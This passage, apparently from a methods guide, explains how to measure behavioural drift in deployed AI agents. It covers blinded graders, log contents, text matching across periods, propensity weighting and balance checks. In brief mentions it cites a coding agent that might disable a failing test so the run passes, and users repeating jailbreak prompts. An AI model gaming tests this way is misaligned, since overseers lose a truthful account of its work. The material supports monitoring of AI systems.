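Replacing the grader can cause this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific rationale for each and its scores still distinguished good code reviews from bad ones. The new versions also ranked the proposals differently, so adding a constant to the old scores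 would not have made them comparable. Refusal labels may change less between graders than grades for research proposals do, but it is safer to rescore both periods with one grader.

A grader behind a company's API can also change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) guards against this by having the current grader repeatedly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already labeled. Since the items and the human labels never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the human labels and the grader's scores must come from the grader. This method detected a change of grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, because each extra test is another chance to be wrong.

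Fixed items can't show how the grader handles a style of reply that the agent adopted later. A grader that recognized March's blunt refusals may miss September's tactful ones, so people should also label a fresh sample from each period. If the agent's replies grow longer over the year, a verbosity bias in the grader could also look like drift. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that five recent language-model judges had almost lost the bias toward a response's position in a pair, but all still had a verbosity bias.

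The grader should not know which period a case comes from. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached dates to pairs of responses and then swapped them. On one dataset, GPT-4o chose a response 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were reversed. For Gemini the difference was 16 points. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that graders rarely mention the date in their explanations, so reading those explanations would not expose the problem. The effect is probably far smaller for dates as close as March and September, but blinding the grader takes almost no effort.

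The analyst blinds the grader by removing timestamps and version names and shuffling the two periods together. If a date matters to the decision, the analyst can replace it with an interval, such as "32 days after delivery". Blinding is rarely complete, because details such as a customer's mention of Christmas shopping can still give away the month. In *ConMem* (2026), a judge also compares responses blind, without knowing which were written with access to a memory.

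### What the log has to contain

| Field | What it is for | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Assigning each case to a period | No comparison over time is possible |
| Exact model version | Separating updates from other changes | Two models can hide under one name |
| System prompt and tool list | Identifying the agent's instructions and options | A new instruction can look like drift |
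| Retrieved memory | Estimating change with and without memory | Only the combined change is measurable |
| Tool results, in order | Establishing what the agent knew before it acted | Different situations can look identical |
| User identifier, scrambled | Grouping requests from the same person | Results look more precise than they are |

Public logs differ widely in which of these fields they include. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection, lacks the timestamps, user identifiers, exact model versions and randomness settings that WildChat includes, as Kireyev notes. Its users could also adjust the randomness settings, and one of its model names covers several versions with no record of when the version changed. Because of these gaps, the log can't support a study of drift, though it can support some other research on chatbots.

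User identifiers are needed to estimate precision, because conversations from the same user are not independent. For the GPT-4-Turbo snapshot, Kireyev estimated how much a refusal reduces the chance that a user continues. The 95% confidence interval was 2.4 percentage points wide when every conversation was treated as independent, but 12.6 points wide after accounting for repeated conversations from the same users. An estimate of drift must also account for repeat users, because one persistent customer can supply hundreds of nearly identical cases.

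The operator needs to record the exact text that the system retrieved from memory for each request. A copy of the whole memory store is not enough, especially since agents may rewrite their memories later. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that the memory effects that can be learned from a log depend on what the system retrieved. If the refund system retrieves a lenient precedent for every late return, the log contains no late return that the agent handled without one, so the operator can't isolate the precedent's effect.

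The more detail a log contains, the more it reveals about users. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues let no person read the conversations. Language models extracted the features and left out private details, and the researchers then dropped any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations. An analyst who works this way can't match rare situations or read two matched conversations to check whether they are alike. Removing personal details also means the analyst sees less than the agent did. If the agent read a letter about a child's illness but the log records only "document attached", the request will look the same as one that came with a very different document.

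Deleted conversations are a harder problem, because rescoring both periods requires the text of both. If the operator keeps embeddings of the deleted conversations, it can still use them for matching, but it can't apply a new rubric to them. An operator that has to delete March's conversations before September can score them first with an open-weight model, keep a copy of that model, and use it to score September's conversations. This works only for actions the operator thought to score in March. Keeping a sample of conversations from users who consent is more flexible, although their requests may differ from everyone else's.

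## Finding comparable situations at different times

Once the actions in both periods have scores, the analyst needs comparable requests from March and September. *Matching* pairs each situation from one period with a closely similar one from the other. Statisticians have long matched people on numbers such as age and income, but an agent's situations are mostly text, and two long texts are almost never identical.

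Political scientists have also worked on this problem. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) studied what happens to Chinese social media users after a censor deletes one of their posts. Censored users write about different things from other users, so comparing them with all other users would mislead. The researchers instead compared similar users who had written nearly identical posts, where censors had deleted one post and missed the other. They started with 4,685 users and ended with 879 matched posts. Users whose posts had been censored were more likely to be censored again later.

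Researchers studying drift can run the same search with "March" and "September" in place of "deleted" and "missed". Roberts and colleagues, and the others who developed or used text matching, were not studying drift, so drift researchers can use their lessons about matching but not their estimates.

### The procedure, step by step

*Matching with Text Data* (Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues, 2018) describes a general procedure: represent the texts, choose how to measure the distance between them, match them, judge the quality of the matches, and only then estimate an effect. An analyst could apply it to the refund agent, using 1,000 requests from each month.

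The analyst first converts each situation into a form a computer can compare, using only what came before the agent's first relevant act. The analyst can code some of this information as features, such as whether the customer attached proof of hardship, how long ago the return window closed and which tools the agent had. The customer's message can be converted into a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

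The usual measure of how alike two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and much lower when the texts have little in common. If $x_i$ stands for the coded features of request $i$, a simple distance that uses both kinds of information is

$$d(i, j) = \begin{cases} 1 - \cos(u_i, u_j) & \text{if } x_i = x_j,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

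A request with proof then never pairs with one without it, however similar the wording.

The analyst also needs a maximum distance between paired requests, which statisticians call a *caliper*. Without one, every request gets a match, so a complaint about a stolen parcel may be paired with a message about a broken blender if nothing closer exists. A sensible way to set the caliper is to read pairs at increasing distances, with the agent's actions hidden, and stop where the two customers would deserve different answers under the same policy. Hiding the actions keeps the analyst from choosing the caliper that gives the most interesting result.

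The analyst then matches each September request to the closest March request within the caliper, using each March request only once or allowing reuse. Reuse produces closer pairs, but if one March request is matched to forty September requests, much of the estimate depends on a single decision by the agent. Starting from September's requests shows how differently the agent now treats September's traffic. To measure the change for March's traffic, the analyst starts from March's requests instead.

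Before looking at the results, someone should read a sample of the pairs. Roberts and colleagues recommend checking for two faults: the representation may have erased an important distinction, such as that between a parade and a protest, or the caliper may be too loose. One of their own pairs shows how hard this check is. The deleted post described people in the city of Shifang refusing to serve food to police officers. The post matched with it announced that the city government had listened to the public and cancelled an industrial project. Both concern the same dispute, but a censor could easily have had a reason to treat them differently.

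Requests without a partner drop out, so the estimate applies only to the requests that were matched. Compared with the full sample, the matched posts in the censorship study discussed environmental protests more often and human rights lawyers and central politics less often. The analyst should report how many requests dropped out and what kind they were.

If $n$ pairs are left, and the agent granted only the September request in $n_+$ of them and only the March request in $n_-$, the estimated change in the grant rate is $(n_+ - n_-)/n$. For example, if $n = 500$, $n_+ = 60$ and $n_- = 20$, the estimated increase is 8 percentage points. A single pair with different outcomes is very little evidence of a change, because models respond with some randomness. The GPT-4-Turbo snapshot that refused the same cartoon request nine times out of ten would give different answers in about 18% of random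 pairs of that request without having changed. These random differences are equally likely in either direction, so they tend to cancel out over many pairs.

### More pairs or better pairs

Looser matching rules find more pairs, but the matches are worse. Mozer and colleagues measured this trade-off on 3,361 news articles from Fox News and CNN. They used 130 combinations of text representation and distance measure to look for pairs that covered the same story. Volunteers and paid online workers rated a sample of 505 pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (the same event).

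Many of the combinations used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text by how much of it belongs to each topic. Two articles matched if, for every topic, their amounts fell into the same bin, such as "little" or "much". Other combinations compared the articles' full word counts by cosine similarity.

| Method | Pairs found | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
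| 10 topics, two bins each | 1,605 | 1.4 |
| 30 topics, three bins each | 50 | 5.7 |
| Word counts, cosine similarity | 582 | 7.1 |

Matching by coarse topic is similar to comparing an agent's behavior within "relationships" or "software development", and readers considered most of the resulting pairs nearly unrelated. Adding topics and bins improved the pairs but left very few of them. Matching by word counts did well on both the quality and the number of pairs, probably because word counts preserve names such as "AirAsia" that identify a story.

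This ranking may not hold for an agent's log. The experiment's embeddings were averages of single-word vectors, a much cruder method than today's. It also judged pairs by whether they told the same story, while an operator needs pairs of requests that deserve the same decision. Mozer and colleagues advise analysts to run their own test, and they found a way to do so with fewer human ratings. A statistical model trained on their 505 rated pairs predicted readers' ratings of 472 new pairs with a correlation of 0.94. An operator could have people rate a few hundred pairs of requests, then train a similar model to predict ratings for the rest.

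The choice of matching method also determines which cases are compared. Of the 30,647 pairs that at least one method found, 77% were found by only one. If drift appears under one method but not under another equally good one, the evidence for it is therefore weak.

*Template matching* is useful when there are more than two periods. Silber and colleagues introduced it in 2014 to compare hospitals that treat different mixes of patients. Mozer and colleagues applied it to 13 news outlets. They chose 150 articles that represented the whole collection, then found 150 similar ones from each outlet. After this adjustment, Breitbart, Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* looked somewhat more favorable to Democrats and less favorable to Republicans, so part of their apparent slant came from which stories they covered. An operator could pick 150 typical requests and look for their closest counterparts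 in every month of the log. The months would then have nearly the same mix of requests, whereas pairing March with April and April with May would compare different kinds of request each time.

### What counts as the same request

| Rule for a pair | What it handles well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Needs no judgment about similarity | Any rewording, and differences in attached files or memory |
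| Shared template | Finds forms and automated prompts with new details filled in | Whether the details should change the decision |
| Same coded features | Guarantees agreement on what the analyst knows to matter | Everything the analyst did not think to code |
| Nearest neighbor in embeddings | Finds the same request in other words | Small details that decide the case |

Identical messages can come from different situations. "Can I get my money back?" may be about a pair of socks or a faulty heater, and only the order record shows which. Embeddings can also rate two situations as similar because most of the text matches, even when the deciding detail differs. For example, two refund requests may be identical except that one parcel arrived 23 days ago and the other 32 days ago. If the return window is 30 days, only the second request needs an exception.

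These rules work best in combination. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) comb
ines exact matching with nearest neighbors to study whether people respond with more curiosity when a chatbot asks a probing question, such as what assumptions they are making, than when it asks a routine one. The researchers paired each probing question with a routine one from the same model family and broad topic, choosing the nearest neighbor on seven features, including the length of the user's previous message, the number of questions in it and the position in the conversation.

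The design suits a study of drift well, with task type and system prompt as the blocks, but the features would need to change. All seven are counts or positions, so a pair can match on them and still be about unrelated subjects. The topic labels came from keyword rules, which can leave most of a log unsorted. In a later breakdown by nine named contexts, 78.7% of cases fell under "other". Pairs also differed in some of the features, especially the length of the chatbot's response, and Borah and colleagues adjusted for this with regression. One feature, total conversation length, includes turns after the question. A drift study should leave it out because the agent's own action can affect it.

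### What real pairs look like

Kireyev published examples of the pairs used in the study of refusals, which matched refused prompts with answered ones to measure how a refusal affects whether the user continues. The examples show how matching works on real chat logs, but they include no comparison over time.

The closest pairs of conversations began with identical requests. In one pair, both conversations began with a request to Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot, for a violent speech that a gangster might give his younger brothers. Vicuna refused in one conversation and complied in the other.

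Two prompts from the same template were a looser match, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. One asked for something bad to say when cursing at neighbors, and the other asked for something harmful to say when destroying someone else's house. Whether they are the same situation depends on the policy, since a chatbot could reasonably help with the first and refuse the second.

Kireyev also tried matching on the moderation score alone, which produced absurd pairs. "Write a python code to destroy world" was paired with a medical exam question about compression of the facial nerve, because the moderation tool had given both a score of about 0.012. The same exam question was also paired with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its rules. For the larger Vicuna-33b, matching on the score alone suggested that a refusal made users 33 percentage points less likely to continue. Matching on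 the text as well reduced the estimate to 13 points.

Roberts and colleagues describe the same problem with any single score. If posts about protests and posts about pornography are equally likely to be deleted, matching on that likelihood will pair them. Weighting methods can still use a score to balance large groups on average, but a reader can't tell from such pairs whether the adjustment worked.

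Matching more closely left fewer pairs. Of the 537 risky prompts that Vicuna-13b had refused, only 61 had a match with similar text and a similar score.

### What changes when the groups are two periods

Kireyev's study examines the refusal as a possible cause of what the user does next, whereas in a drift study the refusal is the outcome and the period takes the place of the cause. This affects the use of matched pairs in several ways.

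Kireyev could treat identical prompts almost as an experiment, because the model's randomness determined which of them got a refusal. The time at which a request arrives is not randomly assigned. People who send the same words half a year apart may differ in ways the log doesn't record, and those differences could confound a comparison even when the text matches exactly.

A drift study can use cases that were useless to Kireyev. Measuring the effect of a refusal requires both refusals and answers to similar prompts, so a model that refuses nearly everything of one kind provides little information about that effect. For drift, a kind of request that the agent always refused in March and always grants in September is the clearest evidence. A drift study does need each kind of request to occur in both periods.

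Comparable situations from different times are hard to find. In the three largest WildChat groups, 85 to 96% of Kireyev's text-matched pairs came from the same calendar month. That doesn't matter for studying how users react to refusals, but same-month pairs can't reveal a change between months. Kireyev's method looked for good matches regardless of date, so a search restricted to different months would find more usable pairs than the remaining 4 to 15%, though many would be less closely matched. The same-month pairs are still worth keeping because they show how often the agent contradicts itself when it has had little time to change.

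### Same user or different users?

In those three groups, both requests in 77 to 84% of the pairs also came from the same IP address, which usually means the same person sent them. For example, somebody asked the GPT-4-Turbo snapshot twice in one month whether it would create a game that models everything about the Second World War. The snapshot refused once and answered once.

Pairs from the same user are attractive for a drift study because they hold constant much that a log leaves out, such as the person's purpose, job and honesty. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people's habits with a chatbot change little, so someone who sends the same request in March and September probably wants the same thing both times.

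But users choose which requests to repeat, and the agent's earlier response can influence that choice. Suppose an unchanged agent answers a borderline prompt half the time. Users who got an answer in March save the prompt and send it again in September, while those who got a refusal give up. Among the users who return, the refusal rate for that prompt rises from 0% to 50%, so the agent seems much stricter than before. If refused users are the ones who try again, the agent seems more lenient instead. Kireyev's main result gives some reason to expect the first pattern, since a refusal by the GPT-4-Turbo snapshot made users about 13 percentage points less likely to send another message. That effect is within one conversation, and nobody has measured whether it lasts for months.

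An agent's memory also makes situations harder to compare. By September the agent may have stored what happened in March, so it would face a different situation even if the same user sent the same words.

Pairing prompts from different users avoids the problem of selective repetition, but such pairs are harder to find. When Kireyev excluded pairs from the same address and looked for the best match among other users, the number of pairs roughly halved and their average similarity fell to between 0.90 and 0.93. For the GPT-4-Turbo snapshot, the estimated effect of a refusal rose from 12 to 28 percentage points. Kireyev warns against comparing these figures directly, because the looser search also changed which prompts were in the sample. A drift study should report results for both kinds of pair and treat a large difference between the estimates as a sign that something about the users affects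 the result.

Same-user pairs also cover only people who keep using the service. After filtering, Hicke and Tomlinson's WildChat data had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of 1.4 per address. In Bing Copilot, people who used the service on at least 26 days during the study period asked about programming more often than occasional users, and about travel less than half as often. Newcomers caused most of the change in Copilot's traffic, but they have no conversations from earlier months to pair with their later ones.

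An IP address is also a poor stand-in for a person, because many people at a university may share one and a single phone may use several. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in too many places or languages. These addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. A company whose customers log in can use their accounts instead, which identify people much better.

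### Long tasks rarely repeat, but single decisions do

A customer's opening message is short enough to have close counterparts, but the full record of a coding agent's work on a repository is too long to have them. Each command's output shapes the next command, so even if two runs of a similar task had an 80% chance of staying alike at each step, they would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of still being alike after 50 steps.

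The analyst can instead match on the state just before a single decision. Suppose the agent finds that a test fails for reasons unrelated to its change. It can repair the fault, report it, or disable the test so that the run passes. The choice depends on fairly few things: what the user said about tests, whether the agent has permission to edit them, the error message, and what the agent has already tried. Two tasks in different programming languages can match on most of these. A thousand tasks that each have no match as a whole might contain hundreds of such decisions.

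Before comparing situations, the analyst has to choose the decision and list its relevant features. The list will always leave out most of the context, but it should at least include how much text the agent had accumulated, since experiments by Geng and colleagues suggest that seemingly unrelated passages can shift a model's choices.

Matching on the state has the same drawbacks as matching on a later turn of a conversation. If September's agent has learned to avoid the easy failures, the comparison misses that improvement, and the agent may switch off more tests than before only because the failures it still faces are harder. It is therefore best to also compare whole tasks by their starting conditions, even if those matches are looser. A long task can also contain many decisions, which are as dependent on each other as repeated requests from one customer.

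### How often do requests recur?

Most figures on how often requests repeat come from engineers trying to save money. A *semantic cache* stores a model's answers and reuses one when a new request is similar enough. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) cites earlier work that put the share of repeated or similar requests at about 33%, both for web searches and for chat logs. In a stream of web searches analyzed in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), 70% of queries had a paraphrase somewhere in the stream. The figures differ partly because of the counting method. When a question appears in two versions, only the second is a repetition for a cache, but both count as having a paraphrase. The result also depends on the size of the log and on how much rewording still counts as the same question.

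Similar requests recur much more often in some tasks than in others. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) reports that, in one production system, a cache could serve 55% of code generation requests, 12% of conversation requests and 6% of medical questions. If other logs are similar, a matched comparison would reveal most about routine coding and least about medical conversations, where a change in the agent's priorities could do more harm.

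A match that is good enough for a cache may be too loose for a drift study. *TweakLLM* (2025), which proposes having a small model adapt stored answers to new requests, argues that in practice only nearly identical or heavily templated requests can safely share an answer. If two requests need different answers, a difference in how the agent handled them is not evidence that the agent changed.

To detect drift, similar situations have to appear in both periods. The most relevant measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. For every pair of months, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calculated the share of prompts in one month that had an exact or very similar copy in the other. Duplication was high within months and still substantial between them. This is encouraging, although people who visit a site to compare models probably reuse their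 favorite test questions more than a shop's customers do. Before planning a matched study, an operator should calculate the same share for its own log, which takes an afternoon.

### Who and what the recurring cases leave out

A large share of the repetition in public logs comes from software. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a WildChat conversation as templated if its first 500 characters also opened at least 99 others. Such conversations made up 39% of the full collection, and the ten most common templates accounted for more than 15%. The most common, with 200,698 copies, was an instruction to play a character in a chat group for an online game. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) filtered WildChat for natural conversations to train a model to imitate users. It found one template in 81,196 conversations, and 384,336 conversations remained after it removed all near-duplicates.

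Without a limit on how often one template can count, an analyst who pairs identical openings in such a log would mostly measure how the model plays a video game character. Those pairs may also not span the right dates, because nine of the ten largest templates appeared in short bursts after August 2024. But if a company's agent processes invoices that arrive in the same format, the templated requests are its real work. They are also close to ideal for detecting drift, since the wording stays fixed and nobody designed them as a test.

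Matched pairs also overrepresent persistent users. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that 40 to 50% of each month's prompts were duplicates, and that the 39% of users who never repeated a prompt wrote only 3% of all prompts. In chat logs, some users may repeat prompts to jailbreak the model. For the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5-Turbo, 455 of Kireyev's 739 text-matched pairs had nearly identical wording, and in one published example a user had sent the same jailbreak twice. Developers train models to resist well-known jailbreaks, so a new version might refuse these prompts far more often and treat other requests as before. The matched pairs would then greatly overstate the change. Counting each user and template only once, or weighting the pairs to resemble the full traffic, reduces this problem, but neither method can represent kinds of request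 that never recur.

New kinds of task are the most serious omission. If the refund agent gains the ability to cancel subscriptions in June, no cancellation request in September has a counterpart in March. Suppose 350 of September's 1,000 requests have a counterpart, and the grant rate among them rose by 2 percentage points. The agent granted 40% of the other 650, but the log doesn't record how many of those March's agent would have granted, which could be anywhere from none to all of them. The change for that group therefore lies between a fall of 60 points and a rise of 40, and the change across all of September's requests lies between a fall of about 38 points and a rise of about 27.

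The ends of that range aren't realistic forecasts, but a small change in how an agent handles familiar requests is still poor evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar work, which is often what its operator most wants to know. When a new task first appears, the operator can start a separate baseline that month for later comparisons, or give the new requests to a saved copy of the March agent.

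## Estimating the change with weights and outcome models

Matching discards every request that has no close partner, but *weighting* can keep far more of them. The analyst counts some September requests more heavily and others less, until September's requests as a group resemble March's.

In this version of the refund example, the case mix and the agent both change. As before, 200 of the 1,000 requests in March come with proof of hardship, as do 600 of the 1,000 in September. In March the agent grants 60% of requests with proof and 10% of those without. In September it grants 70% of requests with proof and 15% of those without, so it issues 420 + 60 = 480 refunds, and the overall rate rises from 20% to 48%. The analyst wants to know how much of that 28-point rise comes from the change in the agent.

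### Making September look like March

The *period propensity score* $e(s)$ is the probability that a situation with recorded features $s$ comes from the later period, once the analyst has pooled the two logs. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of cases in the two periods,

$$e(s) = \frac{n_2\,p_2(s)}{n_1\,p_1(s) + n_2\,p_2(s)}.$$

Of the 800 requests with proof, 600 come from September, so their score is 3/4. Of the 1,200 without proof, 400 come from September, so their score is 1/3.

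Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) introduced the propensity score in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defining it as the probability that a person receives a treatment, given the person's recorded characteristics. They proved that among people with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of those characteristics. In a drift study, the period takes the place of the treatment. Twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million kinds of situation, and most of those will never occur in both periods. The score makes comparison practical by reducing the features to one number.

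With only two kinds of request, the analyst can compute the score by counting. With many features, the usual method is to train a classifier to predict which period a request came from, and to use its predicted probability. Each September case then gets the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{1 - e(s)}{e(s)},$$

which is large for requests that were more typical of March.

| September requests | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Refunds | Weighted refunds |
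|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With proof | 600 | 1/3 | 200 | 420 | 140 |
| Without proof | 400 | 2 | 800 | 60 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 480 | 260 |

After weighting, the September cases have the same mix as the March cases, and the agent's refund rate on them is 26%. In March the rate was 20%. The change in the agent's behavior therefore accounts for 6 points of the 28-point increase, and the change in case mix accounts for the other 22.

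This calculation depends on two assumptions that Rosenbaum and Rubin called *strong ignorability*. The first is that, for requests with the same recorded features, either version of the agent would have treated the two months' requests alike on average. No estimator in this section can adjust for a feature missing from the log. The second is overlap, meaning each kind of request occurs in both periods. Weighting also requires an accurate score.

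### March's mix or September's?

The analyst could equally have weighted March's cases to match September's mix. Each March case then gets the weight $e/(1-e)$, which is 3 with proof and 1/2 without. March's agent would have granted 40% of September's cases. September's agent granted 48%, so behavior now accounts for 8 points and the case mix for 20.

Both answers are right, because they are averages of the same two changes over different groups of requests. If $r(s)$ is the case mix that the analyst chooses as the reference, the change due to behavior is

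$$\Delta_r = \sum_s r(s)\,\big(\pi_2(s) - \pi_1(s)\big).$$

The agent became 10 points more lenient in cases with proof and 5 points more lenient in cases without it. Weighting these changes by March's mix of cases gives $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6$ points, and using September's mix gives $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$. Kitagawa's formula uses the average of the two mixes, which gives 7.

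September's mix suits measuring the consequences of the change. The 8 points mean the agent issued about 80 more refunds in September than March's agent would have issued to the same customers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which studies why prediction models get worse, also averages this part of the change over the later period. March's mix suits a series of monthly comparisons, because if the reference mix changes each month, the estimates can move even when the agent has stopped changing.

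A compromise is to average over the requests that are common in both periods. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a shared mix proportional to

$$\frac{p_1(s)\,p_2(s)}{p_1(s) + p_2(s)}.$$

When the two samples are the same size, the analyst gets this mix by giving each March case the weight $e$ and each September case the weight $1-e$. In the refund example, 36% of the shared mix has proof, and the change due to behavior is 6.8 points. No weight can exceed 1, so a few unusual cases can't dominate the result. However, the estimate describes a mix of requests that the company never received.

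The choice of reference mix can matter much more than it does here. Suppose the agent had become 10 points more lenient with proof and 5 points stricter without it. Its refund rate would have fallen by 2 points on March's mix but risen by 4 on September's. An operator who saw only one of those figures would misunderstand what happened. The analyst should therefore choose the reference mix before seeing the results and also report the change for each major kind of request. These separate changes are usually more informative about values because they can reveal a specific shift, such as the agent giving more weight to hardship and less to everything else.

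### Strata and outcome models

*Stratification* uses the same score more coarsely. The analyst sorts all requests by score, divides them into groups called strata, compares the two periods within each stratum, and averages the differences using the reference mix. Rosenbaum and Rubin used stratification on 1,515 heart patients, of whom 590 had bypass surgery and the rest took drugs. They divided the patients into five equal strata, and surgical patients made up 234 of the 303 in the top stratum and 26 of the 303 in the bottom one. They measured how much the two treatment groups differed on each of 74 characteristics with an F statistic, which averages about 1 when the groups differ only by chance. The median F statistic across the characteristics was 10.9 before stratification and 0.2 after.

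They chose five strata because William Cochran found in 1968 that five remove at least 90% of the bias for many continuous features. Removing 90% may not be enough when measuring drift. In the refund example, the change in case mix adds 22 points to the raw comparison. If a stratified estimate left a tenth of that, the error would be about 2 points, a third of the 6-point change the analyst is trying to measure.

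*Outcome regression* models the agent instead of the traffic. The analyst fits a model $\hat m_2(s)$ that predicts the probability that September's agent grants a request with features $s$, then averages its predictions over March's requests. For the refund agent, the model predicts 70% with proof and 15% without, and the average over March's requests is again 26%. The medical tutorial *Causal inference from observational data in neurosurgical studies* recommends direct calculation within groups when there are few features and plenty of data, and regression when there are many features or some are continuous.

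An outcome model makes predictions even where it has almost no data. If September has only three requests about faulty heaters and March has ninety, the model fills the gap by extrapolating from other requests. The resulting estimate may look precise and still be badly wrong. Weighting at least makes the problem visible, because those three requests get very large weights.

### Combining the two

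The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors. With $a_j = 1$ if the agent granted request $j$ and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate for September's agent on March's mix is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in \text{March}} \hat m_2(s_i) \;+\; \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{Sept}} w_j\,\big(a_j - \hat m_2(s_j)\big)}{\sum_{j \in \text{Sept}} w_j}.$$

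If either the outcome model or the weights are correct, the estimate is right in large samples. For example, suppose the refund agent's outcome model ignores proof and predicts 48% for every request. Used alone, this model gives an estimate of 48% for September's agent on March's mix, which attributes all 28 points of the change to behavior. Its predictions are 22 points too low for requests with proof and 33 points too high for those without. With the correct weights, the average error (actual minus predicted) is $0.2 \times 22 - 0.8 \times 33 = -22$ points. Adding this to the model's 48% gives the right answer of 26%.

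Suppose the outcome model is correct but the weights are wrong. The model's errors average zero both among requests with proof and among those without, so any weights based on proof give a correction of zero, and the estimate equals the first term, 26%. If the model ignores proof and the weights are all equal, neither corrects the other's error, and the estimate stays at 48%.

Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, extended this estimator to changes with several causes, such as a rise in a company's sales from one year to the next. They tested it on simulated data by leaving necessary terms out of one model at a time. The combined estimate remained about as accurate as the better of the two single methods, while the method that relied on the incomplete model did much worse. When they left necessary terms out of both models, the combined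 estimate was also clearly inaccurate.

With real logs, neither model will be exactly right. Combining them still helps because the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is small if both are fairly good. A flexible model can fit its training cases too closely, which makes its errors look smaller than they are. To prevent this, the analyst can use *cross-fitting*, which divides the data into, say, five parts and makes the predictions for each part with models trained on the other four. In a log with repeat customers, all of one customer's requests should go in the same part.

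| Method | What must be right | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | The period propensity score | A few cases get very large weights |
| Stratification | The score, with narrow enough strata | Differences remain within each stratum |
| Outcome regression | The model of the agent's actions | The model guesses where it has little data |
| Doubly robust | Either the score or the outcome model | Both models are wrong |

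### Checking balance

The analyst can check the weights before looking at any of the agent's actions. The usual measure is the *standardized mean difference*, the gap between the two periods' averages for a feature, divided by the feature's typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar x_2 - \bar x_1}{\sqrt{(v_1 + v_2)/2}},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the feature's variances in the two periods. For proof of hardship, $d$ is $0.4 / 0.447 = 0.89$ before weighting and 0 after.

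Medical researchers often treat a difference of up to 0.1 as negligible. *The risk of new-onset atrial fibrillation in patients with type 2 diabetes*, a drug study that uses this threshold, also explains why a significance test would be a poor substitute. Balance is a property of the sample, but a test's result depends on the sample's size. In a log of a million requests, trivial differences would be statistically significant.

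Features that strongly affect the agent's decision need much tighter balance than the rest, and the threshold of 0.1 is too loose for them. If $d$ for proof were still 0.1 after weighting, about 24.5% of the weighted September requests would have proof, compared with 20% in March. The September agent's grant rate is 55 points higher for requests with proof than for those without, so this small imbalance would add about 2.5 points to the estimate.

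An average across features can hide such a problem. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used stratification to compare Reddit users who often wrote about delusion-like experiences with users who did not. They described each user by number of posts, 74 measures of word use and a 384-number embedding. They tried three to ten strata, found the best balance with seven, and dropped one stratum because it had too few comparison users. The mean standardized difference improved from 0.30 to 0.10, but with hundreds of features, some could still be well above that mean.

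Individual embedding numbers have no clear meaning, so checking them one by one does little to identify what is unbalanced. It also helps to train a new classifier on the weighted data and test whether it can still tell the periods apart. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which examines why credit-scoring models get worse, uses a period classifier in this way on unweighted data. An AUC near 0.5 indicates little difference in case mix, so the AUC should be close to 0.5 after successful weighting.

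The analyst should choose features for the propensity model that could affect the agent's decision. A higher AUC before weighting doesn't mean the model is better. For example, a classifier can identify September from mentions of the new school year, which have no bearing on refunds. Including such details pushes the scores toward 0 and 1 and makes the weights extreme without removing any bias.

### Overlap and trimming

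If March had 50 requests about heaters and September had only one, the September request would get a weight of 50, and the agent's decision on it would stand for 5% of March's traffic. If September had none, no weighting of its requests could represent March's heater requests.

The overlap the analyst needs depends on the reference mix. A comparison on March's mix requires every kind of March request to also occur in September. Kinds that occur only in September get a weight of zero, so they don't prevent the comparison. A comparison on September's mix has the reverse requirement.

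*Trimming* drops the cases with extreme scores, which changes the set of requests the estimate describes. A common rule keeps scores from 0.1 to 0.9, so no September case can have a weight above 9. *Clipping* is gentler. It keeps every case, so the estimate still describes the original set of requests, but it treats a score of, say, 0.003 as 0.02, which introduces some bias. With either method, the analyst should report what share of each month's traffic it affected and read some of those requests.

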